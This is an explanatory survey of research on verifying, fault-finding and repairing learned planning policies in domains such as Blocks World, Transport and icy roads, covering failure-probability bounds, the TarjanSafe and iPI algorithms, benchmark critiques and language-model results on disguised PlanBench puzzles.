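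Within 12 hours, the verifier determined the failure probability to within five percentage points in 16 of the 32 cases. The probability was at least 95 percent in ten of these and between 17 and 41 percent in the other six. Unfinished analyses still gave bounds on the probability, from 34 to 42 percent for one four-block policy but only a minimum of 10 percent for ten policies in the 8-puzzle and Transport. Policies with a filter were the hardest to verify, and 9 of 13 exceeded the limits.

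None of the 32 cases had a maximum failure probability below 10 percent. These figures are for the worst permitted starting state, so the average over all starting states may be much lower. They also depend on both the policy and the hazard, since blocks that drop at random may overfill the table even if the agent is careful.

The team again compared its method with general-purpose tools, this time five programs for verifying systems that involve chance. Only Storm solved anything. It finished a single six-block case in 180 seconds, while the new method took less than 80 seconds on the same case.

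### Networks made of logical formulas

Putrich and colleagues changed the network to make verification easier, instead of improving the verifier further. In a formula neural network, every input is true or false, and each hidden neuron combines some of its inputs with "and" or "or". Each action's score is the sum of its weights for the formulas that are true. For the truck, the formula "the load is at least 2" could add one point to the action "drive", while the action "load" always scores half a point. Since the hidden neurons contain only logic, the team could use Z3 instead of Marabou.

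The inputs can be single values, such as "the load is 0" and "the load is 1", or conditions that already appear in the action model and the formulas for goal and failure. Using these conditions made the learned rules about five times shorter on average and reduced the number of cases that ran out of time.

The team compared two ways of training a formula network to imitate its teacher, one of the 26 Q-learning networks from the previous section. In classification, the formula network learns which action the teacher picks. In regression, it learns the teacher's score for every action, including the low scores of dangerous ones.

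Within 24 hours and 16 GB of memory, the verifier decided only 5 of the 26 neural teachers, proving 4 safe and 1 unsafe. It decided 12 of the formula networks trained by classification and 16 of those trained by regression. Most of these were unsafe, especially among those trained by classification. Regression produced 4 safe networks, the same number as among the teachers, including one in Transport whose teacher was unsafe. The largest speedups were for regression networks proved safe, one of which took 43 seconds to verify, compared with more than six hours for its teacher.

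Selection favours the formula networks here, as it does for the goal and failure rates. For each instance and training method, the researchers trained networks with twelve combinations of settings and counted only the one with the best verdict, preferring "safe" to "unsafe" and "unsafe" to "undecided".

On the three icy two-way roads without a parking action, even the regression networks with the best goal rates reached the goal 59 to 70 percentage points less often than their teachers. Classification networks usually matched their teachers' goal and failure rates, but the verifier found fewer of them safe than regression networks. Putrich and colleagues argue that users can choose the best network for each instance, since the effort is worthwhile for a policy that will run for a long time.

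The verifier left 21 of the 26 teachers undecided. By sampling runs, the team found failures in 18 of them, so these needed no proof. Including the verifier's results, 19 teachers are unsafe, 4 are safe, and 3 are still undecided.

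## Finding and repairing unsafe decisions

At least 19 of the 26 teacher networks are unsafe, but repairing them requires knowing which decisions to change. A failing run may contain dozens of decisions, most of them harmless, and some runs fail through bad luck that no policy could have guarded against. Jain and colleagues built a testing pipeline that searches for failing runs, checks whether another policy could have guaranteed avoiding the failure, and locates the decision after which no policy could guarantee this. Cascioli and colleagues then use the located decisions to repair the policy.

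### Bugs and faults

Marcel Steinmetz and colleagues proposed in *Debugging a Policy* (2022) that a failure should count against a policy only if a different policy would have done better. Earlier work on testing for safety had counted every failure. Steinmetz and colleagues' experiments concerned the cost of plans in deterministic problems, and Jain and colleagues applied the idea to safety.

A bug, in their definition, is a safe state from which the learned policy can fail. A safe state in which the policy accelerates towards a wall is a bug, but so is every earlier safe state on the same run, including the one 27 steps before in which the car correctly turned a corner. If another vehicle hits the car whatever the driver does, the state before the collision is not a bug, because that state is already unsafe. Finding a bug therefore shows that the policy can fail later, but not which decision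 is wrong. The wrong decision is called a fault, which is an action taken in a safe state that can lead to an unsafe one.

In the three-block puzzle with dropping blocks, suppose a policy reverses a tower with A on B and B on C. It takes A off and then moves B from C onto A. The second move is the fault, not the first, because the agent could have put A back on B instead of risking a drop. The original tower is a bug because this policy can fail from there and another policy could avoid failing.

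Every failing run that starts in a safe state contains at least one fault, because some decision must take the agent out of the safe states. It can contain several, because the agent may still be safe after one risky move and then make another.

### Steering runs towards failure

Simulating a policy with random outcomes is a slow way to find failures that require several unlucky outcomes in a row. Jain and colleagues instead let the policy make every decision but choose the outcomes themselves, favoring those that bring the run closer to failure. Software testers call this kind of search fuzzing.

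The distance h, computed from the failure condition, measures how close a state is to failure. For a condition such as "the position is at least 16", h is the gap between the current position and 16. If several conditions must hold together, h is the sum of their distances, and if any one of them is enough, h is the smallest.

Suppose a truck on an icy road is moving at speed 1, four locations before the end, and the policy brakes at every step. If the brakes work, the truck stops, and if they fail, it rolls one location further. It leaves the road only if they fail five times in a row, which happens in one run in 32 if both outcomes are equally likely. Greedy sampling always takes the outcome s′ with the smallest distance h(s′), so it finds this run on the first attempt. Weighted sampling picks each outcome with probability proportional to e^(−h(s′)). Here the two distances always differ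 by 1, so it picks the brake failure with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73 percent. It has to pick the brake failure four times, because it automatically takes a failed state once one is within reach, so it finds the run in about 29 percent of attempts.

The distance is only a rough guide, and several outcomes are often equally close. To break a tie, the sampler can search further ahead, one step at a time, until one state is closest, a failed state appears, or no new states are left.

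### Limiting the departures

To confirm a bug, the pipeline has to find an alternative policy that is safe from the same state. Jain and colleagues also studied alternatives that may choose a different action from the learned policy at most r times on any run. They expected a small r to make the search easier. The limit also helps users judge how serious a bug is, since a bug that can be avoided by changing one decision is presumably easier to fix than one that requires changing many.

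If a truck carrying two packages reaches a bridge that can bear only one, dropping a package may be the only change needed, provided the learned policy acts safely from then on. In the three-block puzzle, however, the alternative policy can put A back on B, but the learned policy then takes A off again and faces the same decision. The alternative has to depart from the learned policy each time this happens, so no finite limit on the number of departures is high enough.

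The calculation for a finite limit resembles the worst-case calculation from the first section, with a charge for each departure:

J(s) = r + 1 in a failed state, J(s) = 0 at the goal, and otherwise

J(s) = min over actions a of ( c(s, a) + max over outcomes s′ of J(s′) )

where c(s, a) is 0 if a is the learned policy's choice and 1 if it is not. Where the equation has several solutions, the smallest one counts. A safe alternative within the limit exists exactly when J(s) is at most r. Let x be the value of the state in which B is about to move. Following the policy has the value r + 1, because B may drop. Putting A back costs 1 and leads to the same choice again, so x = min(r + 1, 1 + x). The only solution is x = r + 1, which is above the limit for every r.

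### How TarjanSafe works

The team adapted three known algorithms to decide whether a state is safe, and added its own, TarjanSafe, which searches forward from that state and can stop once it finds one safe policy. Working backwards from the failed states is also possible in principle, but when Schmalz and Jain tried this on larger versions of the same domains, their program ran out of memory while still listing the failed states.

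TarjanSafe is a depth-first search, which means that it follows one possibility to its end before it tries the next. Without a limit on departures, it treats each state as follows:

1. If the state has failed, or the search has already proved it unsafe, the answer is "unsafe". If it is a goal, or the search has already proved it safe, the answer is "safe".
2. Otherwise, the algorithm puts the state on a stack, its list of unfinished states, and tries the applicable actions in turn.
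3. It examines every outcome of an action in the same way, but passes over outcomes that are already on the stack. Returning to an earlier state is harmless in itself, since an agent that goes round in circles does not fail.
4. If it finds an action without an unsafe outcome, it provisionally accepts the state as safe. If every action has an unsafe outcome, it records the state as unsafe.

The answer in step 4 is provisional because it may depend on an unfinished state. If that state later proves unsafe, looping back to it does not keep a run safe. The algorithm therefore tracks groups of states that can all reach one another under the actions chosen so far. For each state, it records the earliest position on the stack to which a run from that state can return. When this is the state's own position, its group does not depend on anything earlier, and the algorithm can record the state as safe.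 Robert Tarjan published this method for finding such groups in 1972.

The search puts the tower A on B on C first on the stack. The only move takes A off, and the resulting state goes second. Moving B onto A can fail, so the search rejects it. Putting A back leads to the tower or, if A drops, to the state the agent is already in. Both are on the stack, so the search accepts the move provisionally. The tower cannot lead back to anything earlier than itself, and the search confirms it as safe after looking at only a few states.

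In the best case, the running time is proportional to the number of states the smallest safe policy can reach, but Schmalz and Jain later constructed problems on which the running time grows exponentially.

To locate faults, the pipeline applies this check to the states of a failing run, from last to first, and stores the results for reuse in later checks. One safe alternative is enough to confirm a bug, but confirming a fault also requires proving that one outcome is unsafe, so the search has to rule out all alternatives.

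### What the tests found

Jain and colleagues tested policies in 13 domains: two versions each of Blocks World and the sliding-tile puzzle, the Airbus logistics problem Beluga, four kinds of road, and four control tasks such as balancing a pole. They compared random outcomes with greedy and weighted sampling, each with either one step of lookahead or unlimited lookahead. They ran every setting 1,000 times per instance.

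No setting found a failing run in either version of Blocks World. In the control tasks, each action has only one outcome, so the sampler has nothing to choose and all settings gave the same result. In the remaining seven domains, the distance clearly helped to find failing runs. The advantage was largest with unlimited lookahead, which also took by far the most time. Greedy and weighted sampling differed mainly when the lookahead was short.

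The number of failing runs doesn't measure how often trained policies fail in general. For the new domains, the team chose the best-performing unsafe policy so that the pipeline would have failures to find.

For the safety checks, the researchers took up to 1,000 states per instance from the failing runs and allowed 30 minutes and 12 GB of memory for each. Most checks took a fraction of a second. TarjanSafe was the most effective method overall, although LRTDP, one of the adapted algorithms, did slightly better in the hardest cases where no safe policy existed. Value iteration, which builds the whole state space first, almost always ran out of memory.

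These results contrast with tests of plan quality, where a bug is a state from which the policy produces a suboptimal plan. Checking this exactly requires optimal planning, and if that were feasible, a learned policy would be unnecessary. Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann (2026) still describe confirming such bugs as a major challenge in *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing*. For a safety check, a loop that avoids failure is enough, and TarjanSafe often found one.

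Limiting alternatives to one or two departures from the learned policy did not speed up confirming bugs. Most safe alternatives that TarjanSafe found quickly were loops, and a limited alternative can't depart from the policy inside a loop. Many bugs also had no safe alternative with a single departure. The limit did help when no safe alternative existed within it, because the search had far fewer alternatives to rule out. But a state that is unsafe within the limit may still be safe without it.

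With no limit, TarjanSafe found at least one fault in 86 percent of the failing runs, and almost always exactly one. The remaining 14 percent probably include runs in which failure was already unavoidable at the start, as can happen on the icy one-way road, and searches that ran out of time or memory. Most failing runs contain a single wrong decision, which is encouraging for repair because changing that decision is enough to exclude that particular run.

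### Changing as little as possible

Cascioli and colleagues repair policies that are ensembles of decision trees, like those that Jain and colleagues verified. Each state ends up in one leaf per tree, and only the numbers in those leaves affect the decision, whereas any weight in a neural network may influence any decision. The repair changes the numbers in the leaves but not the tests inside the trees.

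Suppose there are two trees and the faulty decision is to drive onto a bridge instead of dropping a package. In this state, the first tree's leaf gives 0.5 to "drive" and 0.2 to "drop", and the second tree's leaf gives 0.4 to both. Driving has the higher total, 0.9 to 0.6. To reverse the decision, the repair can lower the values for driving, raise those for dropping, or do some of each, in either or both trees, as long as the changes add up to slightly more than 0.3.

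For a whole set of faults, the method looks for new leaf values that

minimise Σ |new value − old value|

subject to the condition that, for each fault, some other applicable action has a higher total than the faulty one. This is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here those variables are yes-or-no choices of the action that overtakes the faulty one. The team solves it with Gurobi.

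If the repair lowers the value of "drive" in the first leaf, it does so for every state that reaches that leaf. This can remove similar faults that no test has found, but it can also spoil good decisions. The minimisation tends to favour shared leaves. For example, if two faults each have a gap of 0.3 and share a leaf, changing that leaf enough to fix one also fixes the other.

Sometimes no choice of leaf values can repair all the faulty states. For example, two faulty states may reach the same leaf in every tree and have only two possible actions, with driving wrong in one state and dropping wrong in the other. The method then adds a small tree that separates the two states. Its leaf values all start at zero, so it has no effect until the solver changes them.

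The repair guarantees that the policy takes a different action in each faulty state, but the new action may also be a fault. The loop therefore samples failing runs of the repaired policy, finds their faults and repairs the policy again, while still excluding all earlier faults. Once it finds no new faults, a verifier tries to prove the policy safe. If the verifier finds another failing run instead, the loop searches that run for faults.

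### Why the guarantee needs a safe policy

With unlimited time and memory, the loop always ends with a safe policy if the number of states is finite and every permitted start state is safe. Any failing run then contains at least one fault to repair. Each repair excludes at least one new state-action pair, and there are only finitely many pairs. A safe state has at least one action that is not a fault, so the repair cannot run out of alternatives.

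This argument does not hold if a start state is unsafe. A run can then fail without ever entering a safe state, so it contains no fault, the repair changes nothing, and the verifier may return the same run repeatedly. This can happen on the icy one-way road without a parking action, the only one of the 13 domains where no safe policy exists. The team's program stops when this happens. A verifier is also of little use for certifying the result there, because every policy is unsafe, whether or not it still makes avoidable mistakes.

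The guarantee covers nine of the other 12 domains, because the remaining three are control tasks with infinitely many states. It applies only to safety, not to reaching the goal.

### Results in 13 domains

The domains differ slightly from those in the testing experiments. Transport replaces the sliding-tile puzzle, and there are six kinds of road and three control tasks. Cascioli and colleagues trained ensembles of 20 trees to imitate neural policies. They debugged each ensemble from up to 10,000 start states and evaluated it on 10,000 others if the instance had enough. A start state counts as unsafe if at least one possible run from it fails. To check this, the team followed every state the policy could reach, or sampled 100 runs if there were too many.

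The full results cover 47 instances. In nine of them, the fault search or the repair ran out of time or memory. The table gives the range for the other 38:

| Domain | Finished | Unsafe starts, before → after | Runs that reached the goal, before → after | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World, policy ignores costs | 1 of 1 | 1.1% → 0% | 92% → 78% | 1 |
| Blocks World, policy uses costs | 1 of 1 | 1.3% → 0% | 92% → 37% | 0 |
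| Transport | 1 of 1 | 2.3% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0 |
| Beluga | 3 of 5 | 100% → 0% | 69–85% → 100% | 3 |
| One-way road | 4 of 5 | 1–100% → 0–1% | 0–99% → 99–100% | 0 |
| One-way road with ice and parking | 5 of 5 | 54–100% → 0–45% | 45–92%, unchanged | 2 |
| One-way road with ice | 3 of 5 | 100% → 100% | 87–91% → 91–92% | 0 |
| Two-way road | 5 of 5 | 1–100% → under 1% | 0–99%, unchanged | 0 |
| Two-way road with ice and parking | 5 of 5 | 66–100% → 0–12% | 0–18% → 0–23% | 1 |
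| Two-way road with ice | 5 of 5 | 11–100% → 0–2% | 1–18% → 1–26% | 2 |
| Bouncing ball | 3 of 3 | under 1–5% → 0% | 95–100% → 100% | 0 |
| Balancing a pole | 1 of 3 | 3% → 0% | 97% → 100% | 0 |
| Following a car | 1 of 3 | 22% → 0% | 78% → 100% | 0 |

The share of unsafe starts fell in all 35 finished instances where a safe policy exists, and it dropped to zero in 21. Verifiers proved nine of the final policies safe, including six from the 21 instances the team selected for its main summary. In most other instances, the verifier exceeded its limits.

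The share of unsafe starts is a strict measure, so it can be high even when the goal rate is also high. On the smallest icy one-way road with parking, 99.6 percent of starts were unsafe, although 92 percent of runs reached the goal. The repair reduced unsafe starts to zero without changing the goal rate.

Cascioli and colleagues conclude that, outside Blocks World, making the policies safer did not make them reach the goal less often. That holds for Beluga and for the ordinary one-way road, where three policies that had never reached the goal did so in about 99 percent of runs or more after the repair. But six of the 38 policies, including the one for Transport, reached the goal in 0 percent of runs before the repair, so their rate could not fall, and it was still 0 percent afterward. On one icy two-way road, the goal rate fell from 17 to 14 percent. Of the nine policies that were proved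 safe, three reach the goal in less than a quarter of their runs.

In Blocks World, the policy that ignores costs had a single fault. Changing the leaf values removed it, but the repaired policy more often moved blocks in circles. The team also tried a cruder repair, which adds one tree per fault. In the faulty state only, this tree lowers the faulty action's score so far that the policy cannot choose it. This repair also removed all unsafe starts, and the policy still reached the goal in 93 percent of runs. Evidently, making the smallest change to the leaf values does not always change the policy's behaviour the least.

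Such penalty trees did much worse where there were many faults. On the smallest icy two-way road, 99 percent of the starts were still unsafe after adding 989 trees, while changing the leaf values left no unsafe starts. The comparison shows that changes to shared leaves also repair faults nobody has found. The team added trees only for the faults that its own loop had collected, so the comparison doesn't show how a complete loop with penalty trees would have done.

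Sampling found most of the failures that mattered. Without the verifier, the loop produced the same share of unsafe starts as with it, except on three icy two-way roads. On one of these, 46 percent of starts stayed unsafe until the verifier supplied more failing runs.

In Blocks World, Jain and colleagues had found no failing runs in the neural policies, yet more than 1 percent of starts were unsafe for the trees that imitate such policies. Either imitation introduced new faults, or the sampling had missed faults already present in the networks.

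### Using tests during training

Two other studies from 2025 test policies before they are finished. Both use "bug" more broadly, to mean a state where the policy does worse than it could, even if nothing unsafe happens.

Eisenhut, Fišer and colleagues (2025), in *On Picking Good Policies*, use tests to choose among the many versions of a policy that training produces. Their networks learn from a planner on small instances and can then act in larger ones. Four training runs of 60 rounds each gave 240 candidates per domain. The team scored each candidate by how many of 40 validation problems it solved, how many further states it solved and how many of those states were bugs. It repeated the experiment four times, with these average numbers of solved test problems:

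| Choice of policy | Blocks World (60 problems) | Transport (55 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| First to solve all training problems for 20 rounds in a row, or else the last | 39.3 | 37.0 |
| Lowest training error | 42.3 | 34.0 |
| Most validation problems solved | 50.3 | 38.8 |
| Best test score | 50.3 | 41.0 |
| Best choice in hindsight | 52.5 | 42.3 |

Most of the gain comes from using validation problems. The tests mainly improve quality in states other than the official starting points. In Transport, they reduced the share of bugs from 30 percent with plain validation to 21 percent, but in Blocks World the share stayed at 3 percent.

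Eisenhut and colleagues also used the scores during training, by always continuing from the best-scoring version. With a budget of 40 rounds, this raised the number of solved Blocks World problems from 44.3 to 47.8 but lowered the number in Transport from 41.5 to 38.5. Across all ten domains, this approach sometimes helped with small budgets but rarely with large ones.

In *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025) start some training runs in bug states, so that the agent practises where it does badly. They find these states by comparing pairs in which one state is easier than the other, meaning that any solution for the harder state also works for the easier one. If the policy gets less reward from the easier state than from the harder one in every one of a fixed number of runs, the easier state counts as a bug. They repeat the test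 at regular intervals during training. States that keep failing are more likely to be chosen as starting states, and the overall share of runs that start in bug states falls when rewards fluctuate strongly.

They tried this in six tasks, all games or simplified driving, and none a classic planning domain. The number of bugs fell clearly in two tasks, fell slightly in two, and showed no consistent change in the other two. Training this way also produced high-reward policies somewhat less often. Eniser and colleagues suspect that in hard tasks, an agent that practises on bug states quickly forgets how to act from the ordinary starting states. They also suspect that in tasks with few bugs, the agent adapts too closely to those few.

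## What a good score on these domains establishes

Results on these domains can support three claims of very different strength: that one policy is safe in one model, that one method did better than another on certain instances, or that a method works well in general.

To show that a policy is safe in a model, researchers need a proof that covers every run from every permitted start. It does not matter how they found the policy or how many others they discarded. To show that one method beats another, they have to run both on the same instances, with the same time, memory and amount of tuning. To support a general claim about a method, they need a theorem, or at least a serious search for instances on which the method does badly. A longer list of instances is not enough, because somebody chose which ones to include.

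### What a clean sample leaves open

Where no proof is available, researchers sample runs. If a policy fails in a fraction p of its runs, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent limit is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

For the 50,000 runs that Putrich and colleagues used, the limit is about 6 in 100,000, so a policy that never failed in those runs could still fail up to about 60 times in a million. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million runs without a failure.

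The limit applies to the average over all starts. If a policy always fails from one start in a million and never from any other, 50,000 runs have a 95 percent chance of missing the problem. A user whose runs often begin at that start would still see frequent failures, despite the low average.

Choosing a network because it never failed somewhat weakens the limit on its failure rate. For each instance and training method, Putrich and colleagues compared twelve formula networks on the same 50,000 starts, so there were twelve chances of a lucky result. Allowing for this raises the limit from 6 to about 11 in 100,000.

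Seven of the 26 teacher networks had no failures in their samples. The verifier proved four of them safe. The other three are the only teachers still undecided, and a sampling limit is the best available guarantee for them. Sampling missed no failure that the verifier found, but the verifier decided only five teachers, so this is weak evidence that sampling is enough.

Cascioli and colleagues sampled starts and checked each one separately. Where they could follow every state reachable from a start, finding no unsafe starts among 10,000 puts the share of unsafe starts at no more than about 3 in 10,000. Elsewhere they sampled 100 runs per start, which is a much weaker check because a start from which 1 percent of runs fail still passes 37 percent of the time. They point out that a policy can be unsafe even if its measured share of unsafe starts is zero.

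A proof lowers the limit to zero, but only within the model. If the model leaves out brake failure, the proof does not cover a real truck whose brakes can fail.

### What the number of states measures

Researchers often cite the number of states to show that a benchmark is hard. Putrich and colleagues list at least 10⁸ states for Blocks World with four blocks, although four blocks have only 73 configurations, or 125 including those in which a hand holds a block. Their figure is higher because they count every combination of values that the variables can take, including impossible ones.

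The appendix to Vinzent and colleagues' 2022 paper describes the variables. Each block has a position, a flag that shows whether it is clear, and a counter for the cost of failed moves. Two more variables record whether the hand is empty and how many blocks are on the table. With four blocks, a position can be the table, the hand or one of the three other blocks. Leaving out the cost counters, this gives

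5⁴ × 2⁴ × 2 × 5 = 100,000

combinations, of which only 125 describe a possible arrangement. In the others, two blocks may lie on top of each other, or the table count may be wrong. If the 2026 models use the same variables, the cost counters have to supply the remaining factor of at least 1,000. Four counters with about six values each would do so.

| Instance | Possible arrangements | All combinations without cost counters | Size listed in 2026 |
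|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 125 | 100,000 | at least 10⁸ |
| 6 blocks | 7,057 | about 1.05 × 10⁸ | at least 10¹⁰ |
| Transport | about 3.3 × 10⁷ | about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | at least 10¹⁴ |

Transport has no cost counters, so the encoding alone accounts for the size of its state space. The model stores the truck's position, its load and the number of packages at each of ten locations. The load and the ten location counts can each be anything from 0 to 15, which gives 10 × 16¹¹ combinations. But these eleven numbers must add up to 15, which only about 33 million combinations do, so the listed size includes more than five million impossible states for each possible one.

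The cost counters also explain why simple enumeration failed in 2022. It ran out of memory on six and eight blocks because there are so many ways to combine arrangements with costs. Even eight blocks have only 695,417 arrangements, including those in which the hand holds a block. If a policy does not take the counters as input, a failed move has no effect on safety, so a program could drop the counters and check the policy on at most that many arrangements.

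The benchmark still has some value because realistic models also contain many variables that have nothing to do with the hazard, and a good verifier has to work out which ones it can ignore. But the state count then reflects the number of irrelevant details more than how complicated safe behaviour is.

Within one domain, larger instances tend to be harder for the learner. On all six kinds of road, the teacher for the largest instance reached the goal less often than the teacher for the smallest. On the deterministic two-way road, the rate fell from 100 percent for the instance with at least 10¹⁵ states to 55 percent for the one with at least 10⁴⁴. In Beluga, however, the largest of the three instances had the highest goal rate and the lowest failure rate. Between domains, size is a poor guide to difficulty, as the earlier comparison of Beluga with Blocks World showed.

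How long verification takes can depend as much on the network as on the domain. The four-block proofs described earlier took minutes or hours depending on the number of neurons, even though the blocks and rules were the same.

The number of possible states matters least when checking whether a single state is safe. Schmalz and Jain used instances with up to 80 whole-number variables bounded by 70, which could give about 10¹⁴⁷ combinations. Their algorithm still decided almost every state within a second. An algorithm can prove a state safe by finding a small loop that avoids failure, however many states lie outside it.

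### Where TarjanSafe becomes slow

TarjanSafe, which searches forward from a state for a safe policy, was the most effective method overall in Jain and colleagues' 2025 tests. Schmalz and Jain then looked for a problem on which it would be slow, even though Jain had led the team that developed it.

The construction has no failed states, so all 2d + 2 of its states are safe. It has a starting state, then d layers of two states each, and then a final state. Every state has a single action. From the start and from each layer except the last, the action can lead to either state in the next layer. From the last layer it leads to the final state, and from there back to the start.

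TarjanSafe nevertheless needs exponential time to establish this. It can record a state as safe only when that result does not depend on a state it is still examining. Here every state leads back to the start, so the search cannot record anything until it has finished with the start, which happens last. In the meantime, it reaches the same states by other routes and examines them all over again. The two states in the first layer come up twice in total, those in the second layer four times, and so on, doubling with each layer. The final state comes up as often as the last layer. This adds up to 3 × 2ᵈ − 1 examinations:

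| Layers | States | Examinations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 95 |
| 20 | 42 | about 3.1 million |
| 40 | 82 | about 3.3 × 10¹² |

The problem with 82 states would take 38 days at a million examinations per second. Schmalz and Jain state the lower bound as 2ᵐ, where m is the number of actions. Their construction has 2d + 2 actions, so it supports a bound of only about the square root of 2ᵐ, which is still exponential.

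### A remedy with a polynomial limit

Schmalz and Jain's own algorithm, iPI (improved policy iteration), begins with a candidate policy that takes the first action on each state's list, and follows that policy's possible runs. If an action can lead to a state already known to be unsafe, iPI tries the next action on the list. If every action has such an outcome, it permanently marks the state as unsafe. It examines each state at most once per pass and makes further passes until it has either found a policy that avoids all the marked states or marked the start state.

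A single pass can wrongly accept an unsafe state. Suppose one action at the start leads to X and another leads to Y. The only action in X leads to Y or to a failure, and the only action in Y leads back to X. The first pass goes from X to Y and provisionally accepts Y, because it has already visited X and not yet found a failure there. It then reaches the failure, marks X as unsafe and switches to the starting action that leads to Y. It does not check Y again, because it has already visited Y in this pass. Only the second pass finds that Y leads to an unsafe state.

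Each inconclusive pass marks at least one more state as unsafe, so there can be no more passes than states. With n states, m actions and at most b outcomes per action, the running time is at most proportional to b × m × n. In the layered problem, one pass through all the states is enough. In the best case, iPI, like TarjanSafe, only has to examine the states of the smallest safe policy.

Working backwards from the failed states has an even better worst case, proportional to b × m, but there are too many failed states to list. Schmalz and Jain also tried binary decision diagrams, which can store large sets of states compactly. The failure condition fit into one, but after a few steps backwards the diagrams became too large for memory.

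### What the measurements showed

Schmalz and Jain designed their Flappy Bird domain to test the difference in a less artificial setting. The bird can reach the same place through many combinations of upward and downward moves, and it reappears on the left, so its routes keep leading back to earlier states. This gives the domain much the same structure as the layered problem.

Both algorithms had 15 minutes and 12 GB of memory. Across all domains, most of which were enlarged versions of the 2025 benchmarks, the algorithms did not differ significantly. In Flappy Bird, iPI scaled exponentially better on safe states, but the two were about equally fast on unsafe states. This is because the search can prove the start unsafe before it has tried every route.

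The researchers also compared three orders in which iPI could try the actions: the order in the model, the learned policy's choice first, and a random order. All three led to an answer quickly, but the order in the model was fastest, since the other two needed extra time for sorting or shuffling.

None of this contradicts the 2025 measurements, in which TarjanSafe performed best overall. Jain and colleagues wrote only that deciding safety can be quite easy in their setting. Their benchmarks rarely exposed TarjanSafe's weakness, so a good score on them could not show that the algorithm was fast in general. The researchers designed Flappy Bird to bring out the difference, so it is unknown how often realistic problems resemble it.

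The limit on iPI's running time does not guarantee speed in practice either, since a time proportional to b × m × n is impractical if n is 10⁴⁴. Like TarjanSafe, iPI is fast on the large road instances because it usually finds a short proof early. Its polynomial worst case helps mainly when there are few enough states to examine but very many routes between them.

### Help from the experimenters

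Research on verifying neural policies was so new in 2022 that Vinzent and colleagues had no established benchmarks or competing methods. They adapted the domains, trained the policies and programmed the two simpler comparison methods themselves.

They also chose the order for adding predicates. In Blocks World and the 8-puzzle, they left the cost counters until last because these mattered least for safety. In Transport, they described the truck's location first because verification became very hard once they added the packages and the load. These choices are sensible, but they rely on knowledge about the hazard that the verifier would otherwise have to find. The 2023 experiments, in which the verifier found its own predicates, are therefore better evidence that the method can work without such help.

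Vinzent and colleagues considered it more natural for a policy to take move costs into account, but this sometimes made verification infeasible. They reported results for such policies where verification was feasible, and otherwise for policies that ignore move costs. The eight-block proofs, for example, are valid, but they are for policies that ignore these costs, so they do not show that the method can handle eight blocks when the policy takes them into account.

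### Choosing the best policy for each instance

Putrich and colleagues picked a different formula network for each instance. They compared performance using the network with the highest goal rate, and verification using the one with the best verdict. These may be different networks, so the results do not show that a single network both performs as well as its teacher and is easier to verify.

The criterion also changes the totals. Among regression networks whose inputs are conditions from the model, choosing by verdict gives 4 safe, 12 unsafe and 10 undecided cases, with an average goal rate of 57 percent. Choosing from all the formula networks, by safety first and then by goal rate, gives 4 safe, 7 unsafe and 15 undecided cases, with an average goal rate of 82 percent.

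The team justifies choosing per instance by arguing that a policy in long-term use is worth the effort. This is a good argument for a user who needs one working policy, but it is less convincing in a comparison between methods, because more attempts might also have produced a better teacher. The team retrained the teachers that performed poorly, but this does not show that both sides had an equal number of attempts.

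### What the averages conceal

Of the 26 instances, 17 are versions of the road domain, four are Blocks World, three are Beluga and two are Transport. They are therefore not independent tests, and an average over all of them mostly reflects performance on the road domain. A few bad policies can also heavily affect the average. The teachers' average failure rate is about 6 percent, and more than half of it comes from two road-domain policies with failure rates of 48 and 30 percent.

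Some tasks cannot distinguish a good method from a poor one. In Jain and colleagues' search for failing runs, only seven of the 13 domains could separate the sampling methods. The Blocks World teachers did not fail in Putrich and colleagues' samples, so a network imitating them could match their failure rate but not improve on it. Jain and colleagues avoided this problem in their new domains by deliberately choosing unsafe policies, so the failures there cannot be used to estimate how often training goes wrong.

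### A small research community

Most of the verification, testing and repair work described here comes from Saarland University and its collaborators, including iPI, the work on verifying formula networks as policies, and Vinzent and colleagues' 2026 extension to failure probabilities. The teams reuse the same domains and build on one another's programs. Putrich and colleagues adapted the existing verifier, and Schmalz and Jain extended the 2025 testing program.

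Sharing models and code makes it easier to compare new results with old ones and saves each team from rebuilding the same tools. But a mistake in a shared model could affect several papers. The people who design the methods also choose most of the tasks, so they may overlook a weakness that an outsider would think to test for. However, one of TarjanSafe's own developers helped expose its weakness.

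Schmalz and Jain published their code, benchmarks and data in March 2026, so other groups can check and extend the work. Comparisons with outside methods are harder, because the benchmarks are written in a modelling language called JANI, while many planners use variants of another language, PDDL. Translating between them is still a research problem. This is one reason Schmalz and Jain did not test PR2, a leading planner for non-deterministic problems, although they had shown how to turn an avoidance task into one that such planners accept. They also wanted to compare basic algorithms built for the same task, which allowed a fairer comparison with TarjanSafe and a sharper analysis of running times. Their description of iPI as the current best algorithm therefore applies to the methods within their own framework.

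## Language models on the same puzzles

The networks in the previous sections learned from simulated moves, planners or other policies, so the fame of Blocks World did not affect what they learned. But a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text, has almost certainly been trained on the rules of Blocks World, worked examples and the strategy of first putting every block on the table. If the model produces a correct plan, it may have worked out the moves or reproduced something familiar, and a success rate does not distinguish between the two.

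### The same puzzle under other names

*PlanBench* (2022), a collection of test problems for language models, deals with this by disguising the puzzles. It contains Blocks World and Logistics problems in their usual wording, along with copies in which misleading words or random strings replace the names of actions, objects and relations. For example, "unstack" might become "feast", with the same preconditions and effects. A conventional planner treats both versions identically because it does not use the meanings of names. According to *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Drew McDermott introduced such disguises to the planning competition in 1998 to check that planners did not depend on knowing particular domains. The disguised Blocks World is called Mystery Blocksworld and is a different domain from Mystery, the transport problem with limited fuel.

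In 2023, GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 ordinary Blocks World problems, but only one problem with misleading names and none with random names. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that the best model without special training in reasoning solved 62.6 percent of the ordinary problems. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview solved 97.8 percent of the ordinary problems, 52.8 percent of those with misleading names and 37.3 percent of those with random strings as names. The random strings were new, in case the older disguised names were in the training data.

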